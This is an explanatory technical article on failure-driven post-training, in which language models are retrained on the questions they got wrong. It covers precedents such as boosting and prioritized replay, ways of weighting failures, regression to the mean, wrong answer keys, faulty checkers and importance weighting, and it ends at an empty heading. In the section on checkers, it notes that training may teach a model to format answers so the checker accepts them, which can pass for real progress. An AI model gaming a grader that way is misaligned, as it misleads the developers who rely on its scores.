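# Failure-driven post-training: choosing a second stage of training data from a model's errors

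## Background: two stages of training and the idea of learning from errors

Failure-driven post-training is a method of choosing training data for a language model. Post-training is the training a model receives after pretraining, the long initial phase in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Developers first fine-tune the model on a broad collection of examples. They then test it, collect the questions it gets wrong, and run a second stage of training that puts extra weight on those questions or on new questions like them.

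Several groups have built systems on this pattern since 2024, and most justified it by their results. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) also offered a mathematical reason in *Logics-STEM*, a report on mathematics and science models from Alibaba and Fudan University. They argued that training on failures brings the training data closer to an ideal distribution of questions and responses.

### Loss, distributions and gradient steps

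A language model takes a query, written x, and produces a response, written y. It builds the response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each point it gives a probability to every possible next token. Take a query for which someone has already written a good response. The model's loss on that pair is

loss(x, y) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π(yₜ | …) is the probability the model gives to the t-th token of the good response, once it has the query and the earlier tokens. The name for this quantity is negative log-likelihood. If a response has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the whole response has probability 0.4 and the loss is about 0.92. A model certain of both tokens would have a loss of zero.

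Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model to lower this loss on example responses, which now often come from a stronger "teacher" model. A model can have a high loss on the teacher's response and still answer correctly, because it may reach the right answer by a different route.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a query, a program compares each final answer with the answer key, and training makes the correct attempts more probable. Choosing data for RLVR therefore mostly means choosing queries that have checkable answers, whereas SFT also requires choosing example responses.

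Developers care about a model's average loss over many questions, which depends on the distribution of those questions. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on arithmetic questions and 5 on geometry questions. If 90% of questions are arithmetic and the rest are geometry, its expected loss is 1.4. If half are geometry, the same model's expected loss is 3.

The first-stage training data is drawn from a distribution P0. The target distribution, P*, is the ideal mix of questions and good responses on which developers want the loss to be low. Developers don't have access to P*, so they train the model to lower the expected loss under P0 and hope that the loss under P* also falls.

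Training lowers the loss in small steps. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, one gradient step is

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ), the gradient, is the direction in which the average loss L rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice a computer estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. The gradient is an average too, so it also depends on the mix. With 90% arithmetic in the data, geometry supplies a tenth of the examples behind each step, however badly the model does on it.

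### The procedure, once through

Developers first train a model on broad data. They then run it on a set of test questions, check the answers, and keep the questions it failed. For each failure, they look for related material or have a teacher model write related examples with worked solutions. They train the model again on this material, usually mixing in some first-stage data so that it keeps its old abilities (called replay). Some developers stop there, while others repeat the process from the testing step with the new model.

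*LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, 2024), which describes one of the first language-model systems of this kind, includes a sample question about Betty, who wants a 100-dollar wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents, so she still needs 5 dollars. If a model answers 20 after its first stage of training, because it left out the parents' 15 dollars, an automatic check compares 20 with 5 and records a failure. The teacher model then receives the question and its worked answer, with instructions to write a similar question and solution. In the example that Lee and colleagues wrote to show the teacher what they wanted, the wallet costs 150 dollars, Betty has saved 30, her parents give 20 and her grandparents give three times as much as her parents, so she needs 40 more. The new question and its solution go into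 the training data.

The sample is slightly odd because it keeps both Betty and her wallet, although the teacher is instructed not to copy too much from the original. It also drops the step of calculating half of 100, because the new question states the savings. This does no harm if the student left out the parents' gift, but a student that got the halving wrong would practice everything except that step. The teacher can't tell which mistake the student made, because its prompt includes the question and the answer key but not the student's wrong answer.

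### Boosting, hard examples and replay

Giving more weight to errors is an old idea in machine learning. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire formulated AdaBoost, the best-known "boosting" algorithm, in 1995. It trains a series of weak classifiers, each perhaps only a little better than guessing. All training examples start with equal weight. After each round, the algorithm raises the weight of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong, so they count more in training the next one. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the classifiers.

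AdaBoost does badly on noisy data because good classifiers keep getting mislabelled examples "wrong", so the weight of those examples keeps climbing. The same problem carries over directly to language models. In 2001 Freund introduced BrownBoost, a variant that in effect drops examples the classifiers repeatedly misclassify. Boosting has some protection against losing earlier abilities, because the earlier classifiers stay in the vote, whereas a second stage of fine-tuning overwrites the only model there is.

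Computer vision researchers applied a version of this idea to object detectors, which must classify many patches of each image, nearly all of them plain background. They would train a detector, run it over images, add the background patches it misclassified as objects to the training set, and train again. They called this bootstrapping and later hard negative mining. According to *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016), most successful object detectors used it. The paper introduced a way to select hard examples during training, for detectors poorly suited to the usual method of pausing training to collect them.

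Schaul, Quan and colleagues applied the idea to agents that learn to play Atari games in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015). These agents store memories of their past moves and the outcomes, and learn from them repeatedly. Earlier agents picked memories uniformly at random. Schaul and colleagues instead used each memory's prediction error, which is the gap between what the agent predicted and what it then observed. They made the probability of picking a memory proportional to this error raised to a power α. Setting α to 0 gives uniform picking, and larger values favour memories with large errors more strongly. The prioritized agent beat the uniform one on 41 of 49 games.

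They acknowledged two side effects. An agent that always replays its largest errors keeps returning to a small part of its experience and can overfit to it, so they kept the picking random and gave every memory some chance. Picking errors more often also introduces bias, because it changes the distribution the agent learns from and therefore the solution it reaches. To correct for this, they shrank the update from any memory picked more often than it would be under uniform picking. At full strength, a memory picked four times as often counts a quarter as much each time. They phased the correction in gradually, reaching full strength at the end of training.

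Failure-driven post-training omits that correction. Schaul and colleagues wanted to learn faster about the same distribution, so they treated the shift as a defect to remove. Someone who trains a language model on its failures wants the shift because they think the original distribution was wrong. That claim is much stronger and needs its own justification.

### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest predecessor, a method for image and text classifiers that do well on average but badly on some group of examples. In Waterbirds, one of the datasets it uses, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can score well by relying on the background. Such a classifier does worst on waterbirds against land, which make up about 1% of the training images.

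Their method has two stages. First, train an ordinary classifier for a limited number of steps and collect its error set, meaning every training example it misclassifies. Second, train a final classifier on all the data, with each example from the error set appearing λ times and every other example once. The final classifier therefore minimises

λ · (sum of losses on the error set) + (sum of losses on everything else)

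and λ = 1 gives back ordinary training. The limit on steps in the first stage matters, since a classifier that trains for long enough may fit its whole training set and leave no errors to collect.

Liu and colleagues compared this with standard training on four datasets, including CelebA (classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities), MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and CivilComments (detecting toxic comments).

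| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, standard | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice | Average accuracy, standard | Average accuracy, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 16.2 points on average, while overall accuracy fell by 4.2. This is an improvement if the target gives the neglected group a lot of weight, but if the target resembles the original data, the second stage made results worse on all four datasets.

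Liu and colleagues also examined the error set on Waterbirds. It contained 87.5% of the waterbirds over land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. When they replaced every example in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 86.7% to 86.0%. So the particular errors hardly mattered, except to show which kind of example needed more weight. This is encouraging for writing new questions from old failures, at least where "the same kind" is as easy to define as a bird and its background. It's much less obvious how to define the kind for a failed mathematics problem.

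Just Train Twice used a small validation set with group labels to choose λ and its other settings. When the settings were tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, below the 72.6% that standard training reached when tuned with the group labels. A list of errors was not enough without knowing which group the training was meant to help. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, retrained the classification layer on a separate part of the data and reported consistently favourable results against Just Train Twice.

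### Language models, 2024 to 2026

Liu and colleagues could only repeat the examples they had, but a language model can write new ones, and from 2024 that became the usual second step. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and had GPT-3.5 write one new question for each training question Llama got wrong. They did this for ten rounds, each time fine-tuning the original model again on the enlarged dataset. With 74 grade-school mathematics problems and 391 generated ones, test accuracy rose from 1.0% to 19.6%. On this dataset they picked the best round by its test score, which inflates the result slightly but probably doesn't explain a gap this large. *LLMs-as-Instructors* (2024) added an explicit diagnosis step, in which an instructor model analyzes the target model's wrong responses before writing any training data. In one variant, it compares them with questions the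 target model got right.

The newer systems differ in which failures they prioritize for training. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) applies prioritized replay to whole questions instead of single moves, and gives the highest priority to questions the model sometimes solves. Questions it always fails get the lowest priority because they produce no learning signal under GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adapts prioritized replay.

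Other work aims to improve the quality of the new examples. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) addresses the problem seen in Betty's second wallet: a model that writes from a single failure tends to change the wording but keep the same people and reasoning. It therefore groups failures by their underlying mechanism first. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a small model that reads documents, describes checking each suspected error against a verified reference before generating variants of it. The model's developers also keep a fixed set of hard documents out of training and use it to decide whether the new data helped.

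Unlike these, Logics-STEM explicitly describes its approach in terms of distributions. Xu and colleagues treat the first-stage data as samples from P0 and standard benchmarks as samples from an evaluation distribution, Q, which stands in for the target P*. Keeping only the questions the model fails turns Q into a failure-biased distribution, Q_fail. They generate about 30,000 new examples around those failures, compared with 2.2 million in the first stage, and argue that training on a mixture of the new examples and first-stage data gives better steps towards P* than training on more data from P0. On this view, the second stage can be either SFT or RLVR, since both move the model towards P*.

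In the arithmetic and geometry example, if geometry makes up half the target but only a tenth of the training data, most failures will be in geometry, and adding geometry brings the data closer to the target. But if the target is 95% arithmetic, even a test set that matches it perfectly could yield failures that are nearly all geometry, because the model is still weak at geometry. Training on those failures moves the data further from the target. It might still help if the model has almost nothing left to learn from arithmetic, and the proof in Logics-STEM relies on an assumption of this kind. The question is whether training on failures brings a model closer to the target, and under what assumptions.

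## Turning test results into a failure-biased distribution of questions

The evaluation distribution Q gives each test question x a probability Q(x), which is 1/n for a list of n test questions. To turn Q into Q_fail, developers give each question a nonnegative failure weight w(x), which is larger where the model did worse.

Multiplying Q(x) by w(x) moves probability towards the failures, but the products no longer add up to one. They add up to the average weight over the test set, written E_Q[w], so dividing by that average gives a proper distribution again:

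Q_fail(x) = Q(x) · w(x) / E_Q[w]

If the weight is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, E_Q[w] is the failure rate, and Q_fail is the distribution of test questions given that the model failed them. Suppose half the test questions are arithmetic and half are geometry, and the model fails 10% of the arithmetic and 50% of the geometry. Its overall failure rate is 30%. Geometry accounts for 25 of those 30 percentage points, so it makes up 83% of Q_fail.

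A failed question becomes 1/E_Q[w] times as probable as before. This factor is 3.3 at a failure rate of 30% and 33 at 3%. So as the model improves, the second stage depends on fewer questions, and it matters more that each recorded failure is real.

The shift can be large on real benchmarks. Xu and colleagues collected failures from several, including AIME 2025 (30 questions from an American high-school competition) and MATH-500 (500 competition problems). Their smaller model scored 73.3% on AIME 2025 and 97.5% on MATH-500 after its first stage of training. If we pool the two benchmarks, AIME supplies 6% of the questions but about 39% of the expected failures.

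The binary weight looks like a fact about the model, but it has three ingredients. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, which describes a system that searches for questions a model gets wrong, write it as

w(x) = 1 if V(f(x), y*(x)) = 0, and 0 otherwise

where f(x) is the model's answer, y*(x) is the reference answer from the answer key, and V is the checker, which returns 1 when it accepts the answer. A wrong key or a faulty checker can set the weight to 1 just as a wrong answer does.

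### Four ways to set the weight

Xu and colleagues use the binary weight. It takes little compute because one attempt per question is enough, but it ignores how often the model fails. A question the model never solves gets the same weight as one it fails one time in twenty if the model happens to fail both when tested.

Reinforcement learning gives a finer measure of failure because the model already attempts each problem many times. For its reasoning model Kimi k1.5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tracked the success rate sᵢ of each problem i during training and sampled problems in proportion to 1 − sᵢ (Kimi Team, 2025). A problem the model never solves gets a weight of 1, one it solves half the time gets 0.5, and one it solves 95% of the time gets 0.05. The team also started with easier problems because, early in training, the model rarely solves very hard ones and wastes computation on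 them.

Kimi Team also measured pass rates before training, by having a fine-tuned model answer every question ten times. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If the model's true pass rate on a question is 0.2, it has an 11% chance of getting all ten attempts wrong. Success rates also go out of date as the model learns, so a problem it has since mastered can keep a high weight until the model tries it again.

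The two rules agree on average. If a model's pass rate on a question is p, it fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, so the question's expected binary weight is also 1 − p. Over a large test set, one attempt per question gives nearly the same mix of topics as carefully measured pass rates would. The rules differ on individual questions, which matters a lot if a teacher model will write new examples around each one.

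Both rules need an answer key. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) instead used a process reward model, a separate model that scores every step of a solution. They labelled a question difficult if the final step or the average over all steps scored 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scored 0.7 or less. For example, if a solution's four steps score 0.97, 0.65, 0.95 and 0.95, the average is 0.88 and the final answer may well be right, but the question still counts as difficult because of the second step.

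This rule can catch a correct answer that came from bad reasoning, which an answer key can't do, but it relies on the reward model's judgment. The condition on single steps probably flags sound solutions more often when they are long. If every sound step had a 2% chance of an undeserved low score, the rule would flag about 10% of sound five-step solutions and 33% of sound twenty-step ones. The result is again binary, so a solution that barely misses a threshold counts the same as one that makes no sense at all.

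Developers can also group questions into categories and weight each category by its failure rate. For example, four equally common categories with failure rates of 40%, 20%, 15% and 5% would get 50%, 25%, 19% and 6% of the training data. If developers first split a fifth of the data evenly and divide the rest by failure rate, each category gets at least 5%, and the shares become 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%. The minimum keeps a category in the training data even if the test found no failures in it.

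Grouping questions by category averages out much of the random variation in measured failure rates. With 250 questions in a category and a failure rate of 20%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. But every question in a category gets the same weight, including those the model always gets right, and grouping helps only if the categories match the reasons for failure.

Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, used a similar method to train a simulated humanoid robot to follow 40 recorded motion clips. Chen divided the clips into one-second bins, counted the failures in each, and used the counts to choose where 15% of practice runs started. The other 85% followed other rules, including uniform sampling, so no bin dropped out. The benefit is unclear, because training without the failure counts reached its target about 8% sooner, but the robot failed 18 late test runs, compared with 9 with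 them.

To find the failures, Chen also ran separate tests under the conditions the finished robot would face. Failure counts from training were misleading about where it would fail, because training adds noise and random changes that the finished robot never encounters.

Test conditions also matter for language models. When Xu and colleagues doubled their first-stage model's context limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, its failure rate on AIME 2025 fell from 26.7% to 14.4%, a drop of nearly half without any further training. A developer who tests at 32,000 tokens and deploys at 64,000 would therefore write some new mathematics questions to address failures that the longer limit already prevents.

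### Luck and regression to the mean

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.95 on 900 test questions and 0.2 on another 100. If it attempts each question once, it should fail about 45 of the 900 and 80 of the 100. About 36% of those 125 failures would then be on questions the model usually gets right.

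If the model answers those 125 questions again with no training in between, it should get 95% of the 45 right and 20% of the 80. That is about 59 questions, or 47% of its "failures". Someone who had trained the model between the two tests could therefore report that training fixed almost half of its errors, even if the training had no effect.

This is regression to the mean. Francis Galton noticed in the 1880s that unusually tall parents tend to have children closer to average height. Selecting on an extreme result partly selects on luck, which doesn't carry over to the next measurement. The reverse happens with the 875 questions the model got right the first time. It fails about 59 of them on the retest, so its score on the full 1,000 is 87.5% both times.

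In general, the expected retest score on the failures, without training, is

E_Q[p(1 − p)] / E_Q[1 − p]

It is zero only if the model gets every failed question wrong every time. Pass rates between 0 and 1 push it up.

Figures from Xu and colleagues suggest that luck on this scale is realistic. They ran their first-stage model 16 times on AIME 2025. It averaged 8 failures per run, but it failed only 3 of the 30 questions on all 16 runs. So about 5 of every 8 failures were on questions the model solved at least once. Guessing can't explain many of those correct answers, because AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999.

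The remedy is to make more attempts before calling something a failure. Here is what three rules would select from the same 1,000 questions.

| Rule for recording a failure | Attempts needed | Questions selected | Share the model usually gets right | Score on a fresh retest, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one attempt | 1,000 | 125 | 36% | 47% |
| Wrong twice (retesting only the first failures) | 1,125 | 66 | 3% | 23% |
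| Wrong on at least three of four attempts | 4,000 | 82 | under 1% | 20% |

Retesting the failures once takes only 125 extra attempts and removes nearly all the questions the model failed by bad luck. It also misses about a third of the hard questions, because the model got lucky on the first or second attempt. Four attempts recover about half of those missed questions but require nearly four times as much testing.

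The last column is the right baseline for judging the second stage. Even under the strictest rule, a model with no further training gets a fifth of its "failures" right when it tries again. The attempts used to select the questions can't also serve as the "before" score, because the questions were chosen for those wrong answers. Developers need to run the old model again on the same questions, then run the new one. Chen took a similar precaution with the robot, testing every clip four times because borderline clips could pass one test and fail the next.

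More attempts don't reduce the easy questions' share if each question's weight is one minus its pass rate. Even with perfectly measured pass rates, the 900 easy questions get 0.05 each, or 45 in total, and the 100 hard ones get 0.8 each, or 80 in total. The easy questions still hold 36% of the weight, but it is spread over all 900 instead of only the roughly 45 that would fail a single attempt. Squaring the weight reduces their share to 3%, the same as requiring two failures, because (1 − p)² is the probability of failing twice. In prioritized replay, the exponent α has the same effect when it is above 1.

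Still, 36% may not be too much. The model will make about 45 errors on the easy questions every time it takes the test, and these matter to anyone who wants fewer errors. But it is a mistake to treat each one as a gap in knowledge and ask a teacher model to write lessons about it.

### Wrong answer keys

Some consistent failures come from errors in the answer key rather than the model. If the right answer is 15 but the key has 12, a model that always answers 15 fails every attempt.

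A few wrong answer keys can account for a large share of a model's recorded failures, and that share grows as the model gets more accurate. Suppose 3% of the keys in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong, and the model fails all 30 of those questions. If it gets 95% of the other 970 right, it makes about 48 real errors, and wrong keys account for 38% of the recorded failures. If it gets 99% right, it makes about 10 real errors, and the share rises to 76%.

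Under Kimi Team's rule, problems with bad answer keys take up a growing share of the weight as the model improves. Properly keyed problems lose weight as the model learns them, but a problem with a bad key keeps its weight of 1. When the model solves half of the properly keyed problems, the 30 bad ones hold about 6% of the total weight. By the time it solves 95%, they hold 38%. AdaBoost also puts increasing weight on mislabelled data. Kimi Team tried to limit this effect by choosing problems whose answers a program could check reliably.

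Requiring two failures to filter out bad luck can also raise the share of selected questions with bad answer keys. Suppose the model's errors on the 970 good questions are all bad luck, with a pass rate of 0.95 on each. Requiring two failures then keeps about 2 of those questions and all 30 with bad keys, which raises the bad keys' share from 38% to 93%. If the model instead fails the same good questions every time, the share stays at 38%. Real models will fall somewhere between these two cases.

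Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect directly, with image classifiers. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, suits the purpose because people have relabelled all 50,000 of its images twice. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo gives a formula for the share of wrong labels among the failures,

θ = π · c / f

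where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that end up among the failures, and f is the share of all items that do. The 38% above is 0.03 × 1 / 0.0785.

Among images that one standard classifier got wrong, 28% had wrong labels. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong, 61% did. Each time stricter selection halved the number of images, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Only 11% of the images in the strictest group were the hard examples one would want, meaning correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no classifier named anything in the picture.

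The worked example above is slightly pessimistic because it assumes that the model fails every question with a bad key. In Guo's data, all 66 classifiers failed on only about a fifth of the mislabelled images, but they all failed on fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A language model can also pass a question with a bad key if it has seen the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that one leading reward model agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers, which may be a sign that it trained on the benchmark.

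In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine benchmark questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt and decide whether each failure was due to the benchmark (a wrong reference answer or an ill-posed question), the grader or the model. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined every such question.

| Benchmark | Failed on every attempt | Benchmark at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
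|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 failures, about 5%, were the model's own errors. In one PHYBench case, the automatic grader scored the model's answer for the tension in a rope, P/(3√6), as zero, although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. On another benchmark, CritPt, a question asked for an energy without specifying a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

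A weaker model would have made more mistakes of its own, so 5% isn't typical of the small models that usually go through failure-driven training. But it suggests that the method would work poorly on strong models, at least with benchmarks like these. A developer who built Q_fail from those 250 questions would have based it almost entirely on other people's mistakes rather than the model's.

Correcting a benchmark's answer key doesn't eliminate all of a model's failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised fifteen popular benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguous questions. Leading models of the time still failed on simple tasks, including elementary-school word problems. Label errors had hidden these failures, because a few real mistakes are hard to spot among many correct answers marked wrong.

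The harm from a wrong answer key depends on how the failed question is used. Xu and colleagues use it to find related documents, from which a teacher model writes new questions, so a wrong key mostly wastes effort. Lee and colleagues show the teacher the question and its reference answer, so a wrong answer could carry over into the new example. Training directly on the failed question and its wrong answer is worse still, because it teaches the model the error.

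People can check the failures by hand, and this seems to work. For the published version of ImageNet-A, people selected images from photographs that a classifier got wrong. In a sample that an annotator relabelled for Guo, about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Checking the failures takes much less work than checking the whole test set because they are a small part of it.

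Land narrowed the search further with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. A question that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right fits such a model poorly, which suggests that its label is wrong. Across seven benchmarks and 114 models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels. That figure gives little indication of how many bad labels the method missed, and the method needs results from many models, which a developer with a private test set may not have.

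Variations on a failed question offer another check on its answer key. Huang and colleagues' system writes such variations, verifies their answers with tools such as web search and a Python interpreter, and counts how many the model also fails. They do this to find recurring patterns of failure, but it would also expose many bad keys. If the model fails one question and gets ten close variations right, the original key is worth checking.

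### Checkers that reject right answers

The checker can be wrong even when the key is right, as with the rope. Most mathematics checkers are rule-based: they extract the final answer, put it in a standard form and compare it with the key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers. In one of those studies, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Details such as spaces and punctuation caused many of the rejections.

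*TinyV* (2025) estimates the share of recorded failures that were false. Two language models re-examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, and both agreed that 38.5% were correct. The models may have been wrong about some of these, but probably not about most.

Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics. On mathematics, they accept 86% to 93% of right answers, according to averages that Gupta and Joshi report. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three of them on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset with more varied kinds of answers, where they accepted only 35%, 47% and 58%. The 47% was for Hugging Face's mathematics checker. Xu and colleagues used what appears to be the same program to compute rewards for mathematics questions, and presumably to find failures.

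If a is the model's true accuracy and r is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the share of recorded failures that are false is

a(1 − r) / [(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]

If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and rejects every wrong one, 29% of the recorded failures are actually right answers when the model is right 80% of the time, and 66% are when it is right 95% of the time. As with wrong answer keys, the recorded failures become less reliable as the model improves.

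Language models can also act as checkers. They treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, but they tend to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the model under test answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, the rule-based checker would record about 28 failures, 8 of them false. The language model would record about 26, half of them false, and would miss a third of the real failures.

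A missed failure is harder to notice than a false one, because nobody rechecks the questions a model passed. Unit tests, which check a program by running it, can miss failures when there are too few of them to catch a bug. Multiple-choice questions can also miss failures, because a model guessing at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average. Kimi Team therefore left multiple-choice and true-or-false questions out of their training set. They also removed questions whose answers a model could guess within eight tries without reasoning.

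Repeated attempts don't average out a checker's mistakes, because mistakes on the same question tend to be correlated. If a checker can't parse an interval such as (0, 1], it will reject every attempt that ends in one. In one study in the survey, checker errors on eight attempts at the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though question difficulty may explain part of this. Q_fail then fills up with questions whose answers are awkward to write down. The second stage might well raise the score on these questions by teaching the model to write answers in a form the checker accepts, and the developers could easily mistake this for an improvement in mathematics.

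### Learnable questions

Questions that have a wrong answer key, are too vague to answer, or are far beyond the model's ability can all get the maximum weight. Training on them isn't useful, or at least not for the same reason as training on ordinary mistakes.

RHO-LOSS, which Sören Mindermann and colleagues published in 2022, was an early attempt to tell these apart. It compares the loss of the model in training with the loss of a second model, trained on separate held-out data:

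reducible loss(x, y) = loss of the current model on (x, y) − loss of the held-out model on (x, y)

At each step, training uses the examples where the current model's loss exceeds the held-out model's loss by the most. Suppose the current model has a loss of 4 on two examples. If the held-out model has a loss of 1 on the first, the difference is 3, and the current model can still learn from that example. If the held-out model has a loss of 3.9 on the second, the difference is only 0.1, and that example is probably mislabelled or unpredictable. The difference is also small for examples that both models already predict well. Selecting by high loss alone would rank the two examples with a loss of 4 equally.

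Developers could apply the same idea to failed questions by giving a weight of 1 only to those that the student model fails and a stronger model passes. The earlier set had 30 bad keys and about 48 real errors. If the stronger model gets 90% of the real errors right and happens to match 5% of the bad keys, about 45 questions remain, and the share with bad keys falls from 38% to 3%.

This filter drops every question the stronger model can't answer, so the student never trains on problems beyond its teacher's ability. It also does little to catch checker errors. If a checker rejects the student's 0.5 but accepts the teacher's 1/2, the question looks the same as one the student has yet to learn. A wrong answer key can also get through if both models picked up the same wrong answer from the same source.

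In reinforcement learning, the model's own pass rate can serve a similar purpose without a second model. Fatemi describes earlier work that favours problems with an estimated success rate p near 50%, and his own priority, p(1 − p), is highest at 50%. Xu and colleagues drop a question from a reinforcement learning update if the average score of its attempts is below 0.1 or above 0.95. Questions with bad answer keys usually have recorded pass rates near zero, so these rules also remove most of them.

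They also remove the questions the model truly can't do, which get full weight under the binary weighting in the same Logics-STEM report. A question with a wrong answer key and a question about something the model has never learned can both have a recorded pass rate of zero, so someone has to look at the answer to tell them apart.

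## The importance-weighting argument and what it shows

Xu and colleagues build their case for training on Q_fail on an identity from statistics. The expected loss under the target is a sum over every pair of question and response. Multiplying and dividing each term by the pair's probability under the training data leaves the sum unchanged:

E_P*[loss] = Σ P*(x, y) · loss(x, y)

= Σ P0(x, y) · [P*(x, y) / P0(x, y)] · loss(x, y)

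= E_P0[(P*/P0) · loss]

The fraction P*/P0 is the density ratio. It is 5 for an example that is five times as common in the target as in the training data. If we knew the ratios, we could use importance weighting, which weights each training example's loss by its ratio, to estimate the target loss without any samples from the target.

In the earlier example, the losses are 1 on arithmetic and 5 on geometry, and the training data are 90% arithmetic. If the target is half arithmetic and half geometry, the density ratio is 0.56 for arithmetic and 5 for geometry. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 3, which is the target loss, while the unweighted average is 1.4.

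Xu and colleagues infer two causes of high target loss from the last line of the identity. The density ratio may be high, which means the training data rarely include something the target needs, or the loss may be high, which means the model does badly on it. They want the second stage of training to address both.

This reading is a little loose, because P0 cancels. What a pair adds to the target loss is P* times its loss, so a huge density ratio does no harm on a question the model already handles well. Since the density ratio averages 1 over the training data, the identity can also take this form:

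E_P*[loss] = E_P0[loss] + Cov_P0(P*/P0, loss)

The gap between target loss and training loss is the covariance of the ratio and the loss, which measures how much the two rise together. In the example, the gap is 1.6. If the model had a loss of 1.4 on both subjects, the gap would be zero, even though geometry would be just as scarce in the training data.

So there is good reason to test the model on questions from the target. Q_fail combines how often a question comes up in the test with how badly the model does on it, so if Q resembles P*, Q_fail correctly shows where the model's errors on the target are. But Q_fail is a distribution of errors, not the target distribution, and the identity gives no reason to train on it as if it were P*.

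### When the weighted average works

In *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on importance sampling, Owen (2018) notes that the technique can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. The outcome depends on three conditions.

The training data must cover everything in the target, a condition known as overlapping support. If the data contain no geometry, the density ratio for geometry has a zero in the denominator, and the weighted average covers only arithmetic. The average is then 0.5 instead of 3, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Xu and colleagues say the ratio becomes extremely large in this case, which understates the problem because no weight can make up for missing examples. In practice, they use a better remedy, adding new examples instead of reweighting the old ones.

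Importance weighting also requires someone to know the density ratios. *Importance Weighted Generative Networks* (Diesendruck, Elenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes what to do when they are not fully known. If the ratios are known only up to a constant, dividing the weights by their sum gives an estimate whose bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows. If the ratios are unknown, people can judge how over- or under-represented a small part of the data is, and the developer can estimate the rest from those judgments. This is feasible for a collection of faces with too many young adults, but nobody can say how probable a particular proof is under an ideal distribution of mathematics questions and responses. Xu and colleagues never calculate a density ratio. They use the identity to motivate their method and rely on the test set instead.

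The last condition is that the ratios mustn't vary too much. With known ratios the weighted average is right in expectation, but a few examples with very large weights can dominate it. The course text *Monte Carlo Integration and Variance Reduction* measures this with the effective sample size,

ESS = n / (1 + Var(r))

where n is the number of examples and r is the density ratio. An effective sample size of 100 means that the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of 100 samples from the target. The formula is an approximation. Xi'an (2010), in *Effective sample size*, traces it to the variance of an average whose weights have been divided by their sum.

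Suppose hard questions make up 5% of the target and a developer has 1,000 training examples.

| Hard questions in the training data | Weight on each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 861 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 294 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 39 |

In the last row, hard questions are so rare that there is a 90% chance the 1,000 examples contain none. The weights are then all equal, so a developer who estimates the effective sample size from them gets 1,000, the maximum possible, and misses the problem.

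### Questions and responses

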